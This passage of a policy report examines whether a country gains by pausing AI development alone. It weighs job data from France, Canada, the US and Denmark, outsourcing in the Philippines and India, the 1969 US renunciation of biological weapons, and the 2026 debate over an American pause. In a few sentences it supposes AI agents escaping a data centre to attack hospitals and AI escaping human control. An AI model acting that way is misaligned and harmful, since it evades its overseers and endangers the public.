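Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 8 per cent in the least exposed, between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and March 2026. The gap between the two groups was 20.8 percentage points for workers in their twenties and only 3.8 for those over 50, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers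 exposés*. Hiring of young people on all types of contract also fell by 22.1 per cent in exposed occupations, so employers did not simply switch to temporary contracts. Permanent hiring fell most for young software developers, by 42 per cent.

ChannelNews puts the loss in exposed occupations at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. About 20,000 of those would have disappeared even if hiring in these occupations had fallen only as much as in the least exposed ones, so AI can account for roughly 55,000 at most.

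Young people already in work mostly stayed in their jobs. Endings of permanent contracts fell by 23 per cent in exposed occupations, which is why total employment barely changed despite the fall in hiring. Suppose a group of offices used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100. At the French rates they would now hire 72 and lose 77. Their young staff would shrink by only five a year, but 28 applicants who would previously have been hired would miss out.

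The study also compared about 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 described their use of AI as intensive in early 2026. Compared with the other firms, these firms' hiring of young people had weakened since late 2022, but their total employment had not fallen by a statistically significant amount.

This fits the idea that adopting AI reduces junior hiring, but the researchers measured AI use only in 2026, well after the hiring gap opened. Firms that were already short of junior staff might have turned to AI to cope. Interest rates also rose in the same years, and technology companies were correcting for their hiring during the pandemic. Remote work is another possible factor. The researchers suggest that it led companies to write down their procedures, which made the work easier to automate later.

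AI was probably not useful enough by early 2026 to explain the whole gap. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 per cent used generative AI, but only 31 per cent of those, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. These figures could understate AI's effect on hiring, because some employers may have held back in expectation of what AI would do, and large firms, which hire the most people, use it more. The firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the following three years.

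### The opposite pattern in Canada

Canada has no frontier developer either, but its figures look different. Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job departures of any kind, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Most rates stayed within their historical range or continued an earlier trend.

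Between the half-year before ChatGPT's launch and the half-year leading up to August 2026, hiring of Canadians aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs that AI might replace. The hiring rate fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in low-exposure jobs and from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs that AI might replace. These figures alone give no reason to suspect that AI caused the decline.

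In jobs that involve a lot of coding, the hiring rate for all ages fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. That looks like the French result for developers. But the rate had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people then. Mehdi also says American tariffs and swings in immigration make AI's effect hard to isolate. In *The Weakest Link*, the Centre for the Study of Living Standards attributes part of the weak youth job market to the slowing economy.

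Less reassuringly, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, although workers in those occupations were no more likely to lose or leave a job. The Bank measured the change from 2019, so some of it may predate ChatGPT. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 at all levels of exposure.

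### The United States, where the developers are

If building AI at home made job losses worse, the effect should appear in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). As in France, employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of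 widespread job losses.

They also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to help with their work. This pattern is better evidence for AI's involvement than the gap alone, because higher interest rates would not obviously reduce employment mainly in the occupations that AI automates. The gap also remained when technology firms were excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

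The case is still far from proven. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for how much education each occupation needs, and some of it began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the update, adds that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the research, argue that the pattern is not an early sign of AI displacing workers.

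Official records partly support both sides. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found that when ChatGPT came out, early-career hiring in industries exposed to AI dropped abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. It also estimated that monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025, which would leave at least three-quarters to AI and other causes.

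### Danish firms with and without chatbots

Most of these studies compare occupations, so they don't show whether the employers that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. Denmark's records make it possible to check. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations including software developers, accountants and customer support specialists. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared how adopters and similar non-adopters fared before and after chatbots arrived.

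Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out anything above 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. Most users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks. Some moved into better-paid occupations, where their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

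Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had declined in Danish occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their young staff more than other workplaces, as they should have if adoption by employers had caused the decline.

This is the best evidence against the first route, but it has two gaps. The data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves, while the French comparison of intensive users runs to 2026. The method also can't detect harm that falls equally on adopters and non-adopters, so it provides little evidence about the other two routes. For example, if foreign competitors with AI took business from every Danish accounting firm equally, comparing adopters with non-adopters would show no effect.

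### What the four countries have in common

| Country | Measure for young workers | Most exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | −28% | −8% |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15–29, 2022 to 2026 | 3.2% to 3% | 4% to 3.3% |
| Denmark | Early-career employment, to December 2024 | Fell, but no more at adopting workplaces | Not compared here |

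The French and American percentages don't show that France was hit harder, because they are on different scales: a large fall in hiring produces a much smaller fall in employment. But the pattern is the same in both countries, with a gap that is widest for young workers and arises through hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar effects in Britain. Having the leading developers elsewhere did not visibly protect French workers.

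A country can adopt AI quickly without building it. Danish workers, for example, took up chatbots at rates similar to those of Americans. Where researchers find effects on jobs, those effects vary with what the job involves and, in France, with how heavily the employer uses AI.

Four countries are too few to rule out that the location of AI developers has some effect on jobs, and the evidence from Canada and Denmark makes it doubtful how much of the pattern is due to AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because AI can replace workers but can also make them productive enough that firms want more.

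### Call centres in the Philippines and software in India

Foreign clients' decisions matter most for jobs in countries that sell office work abroad. The Philippine industry association, IBPAP, counted about 1.82 million jobs in call centres and other outsourced services in 2024. The industry's revenue was $38 billion, equal to about 8 per cent of GDP. India's association, Nasscom, estimated that its technology industry employed 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025 and earned about four-fifths of its revenue from exports. Both industries get much of their work from American companies.

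Neither the Philippine outsourcing industry nor the Indian technology industry appeared to be shrinking in 2025. IBPAP, the Philippine trade body, expected its industry to have about 1.9 million jobs that year. Nasscom, its Indian counterpart, estimated that Indian firms had added 126,000 workers over the year, or about 2 per cent, while revenue grew by about 5 per cent. Automation would make revenue grow faster than staff, but so would higher prices or a shift to better-paid work. These figures also predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

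The best-known layoffs came in July 2025, when Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2 per cent of its staff. Many commentators blamed AI. The company's chief executive denied this and said the firm could not find roles that suited these employees' skills. He had a reason to play down AI, since clients who think it does the work will ask for lower prices. But clients were also delaying projects because of tariffs and a weak economy, and many multinationals had been opening their own offices in India, which moves jobs between employers without destroying them.

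Clients' hiring for similar work at home gives another hint. French employers have sharply cut hiring of young developers, and *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026), from the French statistics office Insee, reports falling IT employment in France and the United States. Companies that need fewer programmers in Paris may also need fewer in Bangalore. Or they may replace programmers in Paris with cheaper ones in Bangalore who use AI, in which case India gains.

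Filipino workers can use AI productively. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least experienced agents gained the most. With a 15 per cent gain, a call centre with 1,000 agents would need only 870 to handle the same amount of work, but it would still need all 1,000 if lower prices brought in 15 per cent more calls.

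Now suppose that the American client has a chatbot answer 40 per cent of the calls. The centre needs 600 agents without AI assistance, or about 520 with it. A Philippine ban on AI at work would save those 80 jobs only if the client kept its contract with the centre. Under the ban, each call would take 15 per cent more labour than at a rival centre in India, and if the client moved the contract there, the centre would lose all 600 jobs. The 400 jobs replaced by the client's chatbot would be lost with or without the ban.

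A Philippine pause in AI development would affect neither number, because the Philippines trains no frontier models and the client is buying its chatbot from an American company. India does train its own models, but stopping would not make a New York bank keep paying for Indian programmers it no longer needed.

### A pause by the leader

If the United States, which has the best models, stopped every American developer from training stronger ones, however, employers everywhere would have to wait for someone else to make the next big improvement. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so the wait might be about half a year. American workers would get the same delay as everyone else.

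Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would eliminate 60,000 French jobs as soon as it went on sale. A six-month delay would give French workers 30,000 more years of employment in total. At €30,000 a year, that is €900 million in wages, and France would have given up nothing to get it. The delay could matter a lot to someone who is 60 and close to a pension, or to a student about to apply for a first job.

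A pause by one American company would achieve much less, because employers could buy the next model from its competitors. Even a national pause would only postpone job losses from models that do not exist yet. French firms were still working out how to use existing models, and 38 per cent of those in the Banque de France survey said that a lack of uses was the main obstacle to using more AI. As firms find uses, these models will affect jobs whether or not anyone trains a better one. If half of the 60,000 losses would have come from existing models anyway, the pause would save 15,000 years of employment.

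The delay would also postpone any jobs that AI creates. Experienced workers have done well in American occupations where AI mostly helps people, and they might prefer to have the better model sooner.

### Who gets the money

Where the developers are does matter in one respect, because it affects how fully a country can compensate workers displaced by AI. Suppose French companies replace work that costs €100 million a year in wages with AI that costs €40 million. The companies and their customers save €60 million, but if the supplier is American, the other €40 million leaves the country. If the displaced workers found no other jobs, France could not fully compensate them even by taxing away the entire €60 million.

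If the supplier were French, most of the €40 million would stay in France as profit and wages, and full compensation would at least be possible. The government would still have to choose to collect the money and pay it out, and an AI company that runs at a loss pays little tax on profits. But the difference between countries already appears in national accounts. Insee reports that digital investment has contributed more to growth in the United States than in France, even though both have lost IT jobs.

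A leading developer that pauses loses this income, and the formula for harm avoided leaves out that loss because it counts only harm. The Philippines has no such income to lose because it has no competitive developer. Until it builds one, its compensation for displaced call-centre workers has to come from what its own firms earn and save by using other countries' models.

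## The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

No AI pause has lasted long enough to show what happens to a country's people decades after it stops alone. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which secretly kept developing them for more than 20 years. The US government has since declassified many of its documents, and defectors have described much of the Soviet side, so researchers can compare what happened to people in the two countries.

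### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would not use biological weapons of any kind. He limited the country's biological programmes to defensive research, such as work on immunisation, and ordered the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. These orders are set out in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Nixon ended the toxin programme in February 1970, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001).

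Researchers could still study offensive methods when they needed to for designing defences. The United States also kept chemical weapons for retaliation and the tear gas and herbicides it was using in Vietnam, and the CIA continued to monitor other countries' biological programmes. Nixon said he hoped other nations would follow, but his decision did not depend on it, so it was equivalent to a unilateral pause in AI that is intended to be permanent.

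### Why his advisers thought the country would be safer

The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of declassified papers, traces the renunciation to April 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review. Opposition was growing along with anger about the Vietnam War. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) mentions a petition with 5,000 signatures demanding a review of US policy and an end to the use of herbicides.

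In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the military arguments. They considered biological weapons unreliable and hard to control, with "no clearly defined military utility". Nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant in an all-out war with the Soviet Union. An American stockpile would not protect against a secret attack, because the United States was unlikely to identify the attacker and could not retaliate in kind quickly enough. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping the full arsenal. In effect, the advisers were arguing that B, the protection lost by stopping, was close to zero.

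They also worried that cheap weapons would spread. In 1964 the CIA had judged that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some biological or chemical weapons. The historian Jonathan Tucker argues in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the renunciation was partly a misleading signal. Secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, but Nixon wanted other governments to think they were not worth the effort. The trial results are consistent with the staff's doubts, since a weapon can kill many people and still be of little use to an army that has nuclear weapons.

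Nixon also had political motives. He saw biological weapons as a military or political issue, not an ethical one, according to Bidgood and Revill, who cite Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). Wampler writes that the day after the announcement, Nixon had his adviser Henry Kissinger tell White House staff that Nixon's predecessor could not have achieved the renunciation.

### The 1972 convention

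Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on covering chemical weapons in the same treaty, but it dropped that demand in 1971, and on 5 August it and the United States published identical drafts. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

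Bidgood and Revill say the American renunciation helped create momentum for the treaty. They give other reasons for the Soviet change of mind, including worsening relations with China and the cost of the arms race. Both superpowers cared more about their simultaneous nuclear talks than about the treaty.

When Nixon (1969) announced the renunciation, he said he would seek to ensure that the British draft treaty included the necessary safeguards. But the United States and the Soviet Union removed the draft's verification provisions and its ban on research, according to a presentation on the Soviet programme from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The treaty therefore gave the United States no way to check whether the Soviet Union was complying.

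### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet programme began in 1928, so the American decision did not create it. But it grew much larger after 1972, when the Soviet government began applying genetic engineering to weapons. Much of the work took place at about 45 facilities run by Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research.

CISSM gives several reasons for the Soviet expansion. In 1971 a group of leading scientists told the Communist Party's Central Committee that new methods could produce better weapons, largely because they wanted money for molecular genetics. The end of the American programme also gave the Soviet Union a chance to get ahead. If that was a major motive, the US decision to stop alone encouraged the Soviet Union to do more.

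Other evidence suggests that the Soviets did not believe the Americans had stopped. Superiors at the Soviet military institutes told scientists there that the United States was still making biological weapons. American intelligence fed the Soviets false information about biological weapons from the mid-1960s until mid-1971, and after Nixon's announcement this included the claim that a secret offensive programme continued. CISSM calls the operation "inconceivably stupid" but found no mention of it in the available Politburo documents, so it may have made no difference.

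The CIA also disobeyed Nixon by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. Wampler suggests that such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme, but they can't explain its expansion, which had begun three years earlier.

The United States tried to prove that it had stopped by destroying its biological weapons, converting the facilities and inviting Soviet officials to visit. A Russian foreign policy expert later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did.

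Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of cheating but could not prove it until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in October 1989. Russia admitted the violation in 1992. It later blocked visits to its military laboratories and has never published a full account of the programme.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had supplied Kissinger with studies critical of biological weapons in 1969, spent years asking to investigate there. In 1988, Soviet doctors visiting the United States persuaded him and several colleagues that the meat explanation was plausible. Meselson's team reached the city in 1992, after the Soviet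 Union collapsed.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They removed three people whose autopsy samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man. They also used gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives and survivors to check the list and find out where the victims had been.

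They then mapped where 66 of the victims, including some survivors, had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of these places were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, with the military laboratory at its northern end. Five people who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes at an army base inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip that day, and on no other day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses. Animals had also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory on 2 April.

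The victims lived in the country that had kept its biological weapons programme. Five people on the compensation list lived in the laboratory's compound. The official explanation also misdirected some of the emergency work. Posters warned residents about uninspected meat, and officials burned such meat at checkpoints, although the infection had come through the air.

A former deputy head of Biopreparat told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter, and that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city centre. His figure looks too high. At a factory nearly three kilometres from the laboratory, 1 to 2 per cent of the workers fell ill. At that rate, even exposing everyone in the city would have caused 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

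### What Americans gained

Americans no longer faced the risk of a similar accident at their own weapons plants. As with the attack on Hugging Face, replacement was close to zero, but the benefit was probably modest. The Soviet Union had one known disaster on this scale in the 23 years after Nixon's announcement. If an American programme had had the same accident record, the renunciation saved about 66 lives, or three a year. American plants may well have been safer, but one worse accident could have killed thousands.

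The renunciation still left Americans exposed to risks from biological research at home. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to politicians and news organisations, killing five people. Wampler reported at the time that the powder closely resembled what the old American weapons programme had made. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the killer worked in the defensive research that Nixon had allowed to continue.

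Americans also remained exposed to Soviet biological weapons for two decades. If Nixon's advisers were right about deterrence, keeping the American weapons would probably not have helped. It is still unclear whom the Soviet military planned to attack. CISSM found no evidence that the Soviet military ever completed an intercontinental missile for these weapons, and thinks Europe was the likely target if the United States and China were not.

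The treaty's benefits are harder to measure. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) counts 187 member states but notes that the convention still has no formal way to verify compliance. Negotiators spent years on a verification agreement, which the United States rejected in 2001. The Bush administration doubted that the agreement would catch cheats and feared it would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists the ban among the successes of arms control but points out that it has failed to restrain rogue regimes and terrorists.

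Overall, Americans probably gained more than they lost, because they gave up only weapons that their own government considered nearly useless. By doing so, they avoided some risk of accidents and helped to establish a norm against biological weapons.

### How AI differs

Supporters of restrictions on AI often cite the convention. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher names it among the precedents for a treaty. *Restricting Dangerous Research* examines past limits on biological and other research for ways to discourage or prohibit some AI research. In CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis disputes the parallel, writing that "AI is not a weapon" and that governments should amend existing arms agreements before considering a separate one for AI.

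Lewis's objection matters most for commercial value. No American company lost customers when Nixon closed the weapons programme, and many officers already disliked the weapons. A country that stopped building frontier AI would give up products that people use every day. Italian programmers slowed down when they lost access to a single chatbot for four weeks.

AI's usefulness also makes it harder to discourage others by example. Nixon could suggest that biological weapons were useless, since other governments had little chance to find out for themselves. Anyone with a subscription can see that AI is useful. AI also spreads much faster. A government that wanted biological weapons had to build laboratories and train specialists, whereas an open-weight model can simply be downloaded.

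After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it could still rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Nuclear weapons would also help to deter a government from using AI in a devastating attack, but they would not deter a ransomware gang, and threats of retaliation do not prevent people from losing control of an AI system.

Defence is harder to separate from offence in AI than it was in biology. Doctors can vaccinate people without owning a biological weapon. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so a country that declines to build it loses both uses. Even in biology the boundary was unclear, and the defensive research that Nixon permitted helped convince Soviet officials that the US offensive programme had survived. An AI pause with an exception for safety research could raise the same suspicion.

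AI development may be easier to detect, at least for now. The Soviet Union could hide weapons work among civilian laboratories, but training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers rules on such training relatively feasible to verify, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes ways to locate the chips and monitor them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less optimistic. It attributes the convention's verification problems to the mixture of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the many peaceful uses of the same technology, and finds similar difficulties in AI. Both views can be right, because monitoring chips is much better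 for detecting a very large training run than for detecting what someone does with a finished model. As the price of a given capability falls, counting chips will also miss more of the dangerous work.

### What still applies to AI

The lesson about accidents is the least affected by these differences. People near a dangerous laboratory are safer when it stops work, whatever laboratories abroad are doing. The same is true of AI only if accidents stay local. An anthrax leak in the Urals could not kill anyone in Maryland, but AI agents that escape from a foreign data centre could attack American hospitals the same day.

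The history gives less reason to expect a rival to follow. Bidgood and Revill compare the 1969 decision with two nuclear initiatives from 1985 and 1991, and suggest that unilateral steps may work better once weapons development has levelled off. Three cases can't establish a rule, but AI development is nowhere near levelling off, so a unilateral pause may work less well. They also recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because these are more convincing. Destroying a weapons stockpile fits that description better than delaying a training run for six weeks, yet destroying the US stockpile did not convince the Soviet military.

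Soviet leaders did respond to the prospect of inspections. By November 1986 the Politburo was setting dates for destroying the country's biological weapons, because it expected foreign inspections under a planned treaty on chemical weapons. The military obtained delays into 1990, and advanced research continued throughout the rule of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. But between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union removed its stockpile and the machines for filling weapons, which the American example had not persuaded it to do in the previous 20 years.

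## The proposal that the United States pause while China continues

If the United States stopped building more capable AI while China continued, it would be taking a gamble like Nixon's when he renounced biological weapons. It would be giving up something far more useful than those weapons, and it would start with a lead of perhaps half a year.

### Three versions of the proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, so the bill would slow development more than stop it. Its export ban would also hold back other countries, unlike an ordinary pause.

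In a second, milder version, only American companies would slow down, under rules they agree among themselves or that Congress imposes. The third is a conditional pause, which the United States or one of its companies would end if nobody followed. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Americans would keep their existing chatbots under all three.

Most campaigners for a pause want the United States and China to pause together, so much of the criticism of pausing alone is aimed at people who never suggested it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made fun of this confusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing that both countries stop training new models and the other keeps answering that China would race ahead. But China may never agree to a mutual pause, and Americans would then have to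 decide whether stopping alone is better than not stopping.

### The employees' letter, Amodei's three steps and the replies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

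Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, which called for a slower pace and proposed three steps towards it.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check each company's safety work | One company can start alone |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies share safety standards and limit the rate of progress | Several companies, probably with government help |
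| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments and ways to check them | The United States and China, at least |

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals they intend.

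For the third step, he described agreements of increasing difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would be for governments to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on testing models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would reduce strategic advantage only slightly.

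Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Sam Altman promised independent evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path. They endorsed a plan for companies to slow down together, and none of them offered to slow down first.

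President Trump rejected the idea. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he called the companies' worries a hoax. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. But Sacks also told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

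China's government was also critical. Its foreign ministry described Amodei's warning about China as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Writing in the same newspaper, Qi quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026).

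The Chinese replies are weak evidence of what Beijing would do if the United States only paused. Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to object. Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which suggests that people there take the risk seriously, or at least find the argument useful.

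### How a pause could leave Americans worse off

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He says that if those projects got ahead, they would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided an accident, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In January he called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

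Politicians who disagree with Amodei about slowing down share his worry about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* lists other dangers Amodei has described, including unprecedentedly effective cyberattacks, AI-generated propaganda and total surveillance. A surveillance state mainly harms the people who live in it, so Americans have more reason to fear the cyberattacks. A government with much better hacking tools could threaten another country's power grid or hospitals without a physical attack, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to countering such a threat.

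Americans could also lose influence over how the world uses AI. In an essay about two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms. Washington showed this kind of power in June, when a single order suspending Mythos 5 cut off defenders in South Korea. If the best models were Chinese, Beijing could cut off Americans in the same way.

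If the United States paused, a Chinese company would eventually have the best model for finding software flaws. American defenders could download it if the company published the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. But the company could keep the weights to itself or let Chinese agencies use the model first, and American hospitals would then have to defend themselves with older tools.

In the earlier example of a 12-month pause, all these losses belong in B, the harm from lost defences or bargaining power. With L = 5, S = 30, B = 6 and a six-month lag, the pause avoided a net 6.5 units of harm. If B is 15, the result is 5 + 7.5 − 15 = −2.5, so Americans would be worse off. The pause breaks even when B is 12.5. People who agree on the other values can therefore disagree about whether to pause if their views about China lead them to different estimates of B.

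### From a better model to power over Americans

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is much less certain than the race argument implies. He complains that Amodei asserts this danger without demonstrating it, and asks which capability the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last.

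Some leads in AI would not give one side power over the other. For example, China might have more factory robots while the United States had better military software, or an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese one overtake it in October. Bauschard describes a lead that would matter, in which China could use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could not detect the attack, counter it or recover from it.

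Drones are a less convincing example. Using them in a war depends on minerals, factories and shipping, which a better model does not provide. China is strong in manufacturing, but it would be just as strong if American companies kept training. A pause could change only the part of China's military power that depends on having the better model.

One can put rough, invented numbers on the steps between a pause and coercion. Suppose successful coercion would do Americans 300 units of harm, ten times what the unbuilt model would have done in a year. A sceptic and a worrier might agree on four of the five steps.

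| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Sceptic | Worrier |
|---|---|---|
| The pause lets Chinese companies overtake | 50% | 50% |
| Their advantage includes a military or hacking capability | 50% | 50% |
| American defences can't counter it | 20% | 80% |
| It lasts long enough to use | 50% | 50% |
| China uses it to coerce Americans | 30% | 30% |
| All five steps | 0.75% | 3% |

The sceptic adds 2.25 units to B and the worrier adds 9. If B starts at 6, the pause is worth 4.25 units by the sceptic's estimate and −2.5 by the worrier's. Their whole disagreement is about whether existing defences would hold, which military and security experts could study but leaderboard rankings can't settle.

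A 3 per cent chance of disaster is still a serious reason to worry, and people who favour a pause because of a small chance of losing control of AI can't consistently dismiss this one for being small.

Racing is also dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, a research group at Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American interests if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. If the American lead were large, China might think it had one last chance to act. If so, a pause would make war less likely, and some of the 9 units would count for a pause rather than against it.

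He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that powerful AI may escape human control, but assumes that governments will control it when he discusses China. For Americans, a Chinese system that nobody controls could be as dangerous as one that Beijing controls. That danger is part of the harm that other developers cause during a pause. An American pause would reduce the danger only if it also slowed Chinese developers.

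### Whether China would slow down too

There is some reason to think a US pause would also slow Chinese companies. According to The Next Web, three US security agencies in September 2026 accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. If Chinese companies advance mainly by copying, they will slow down when there are no new American models to copy from.

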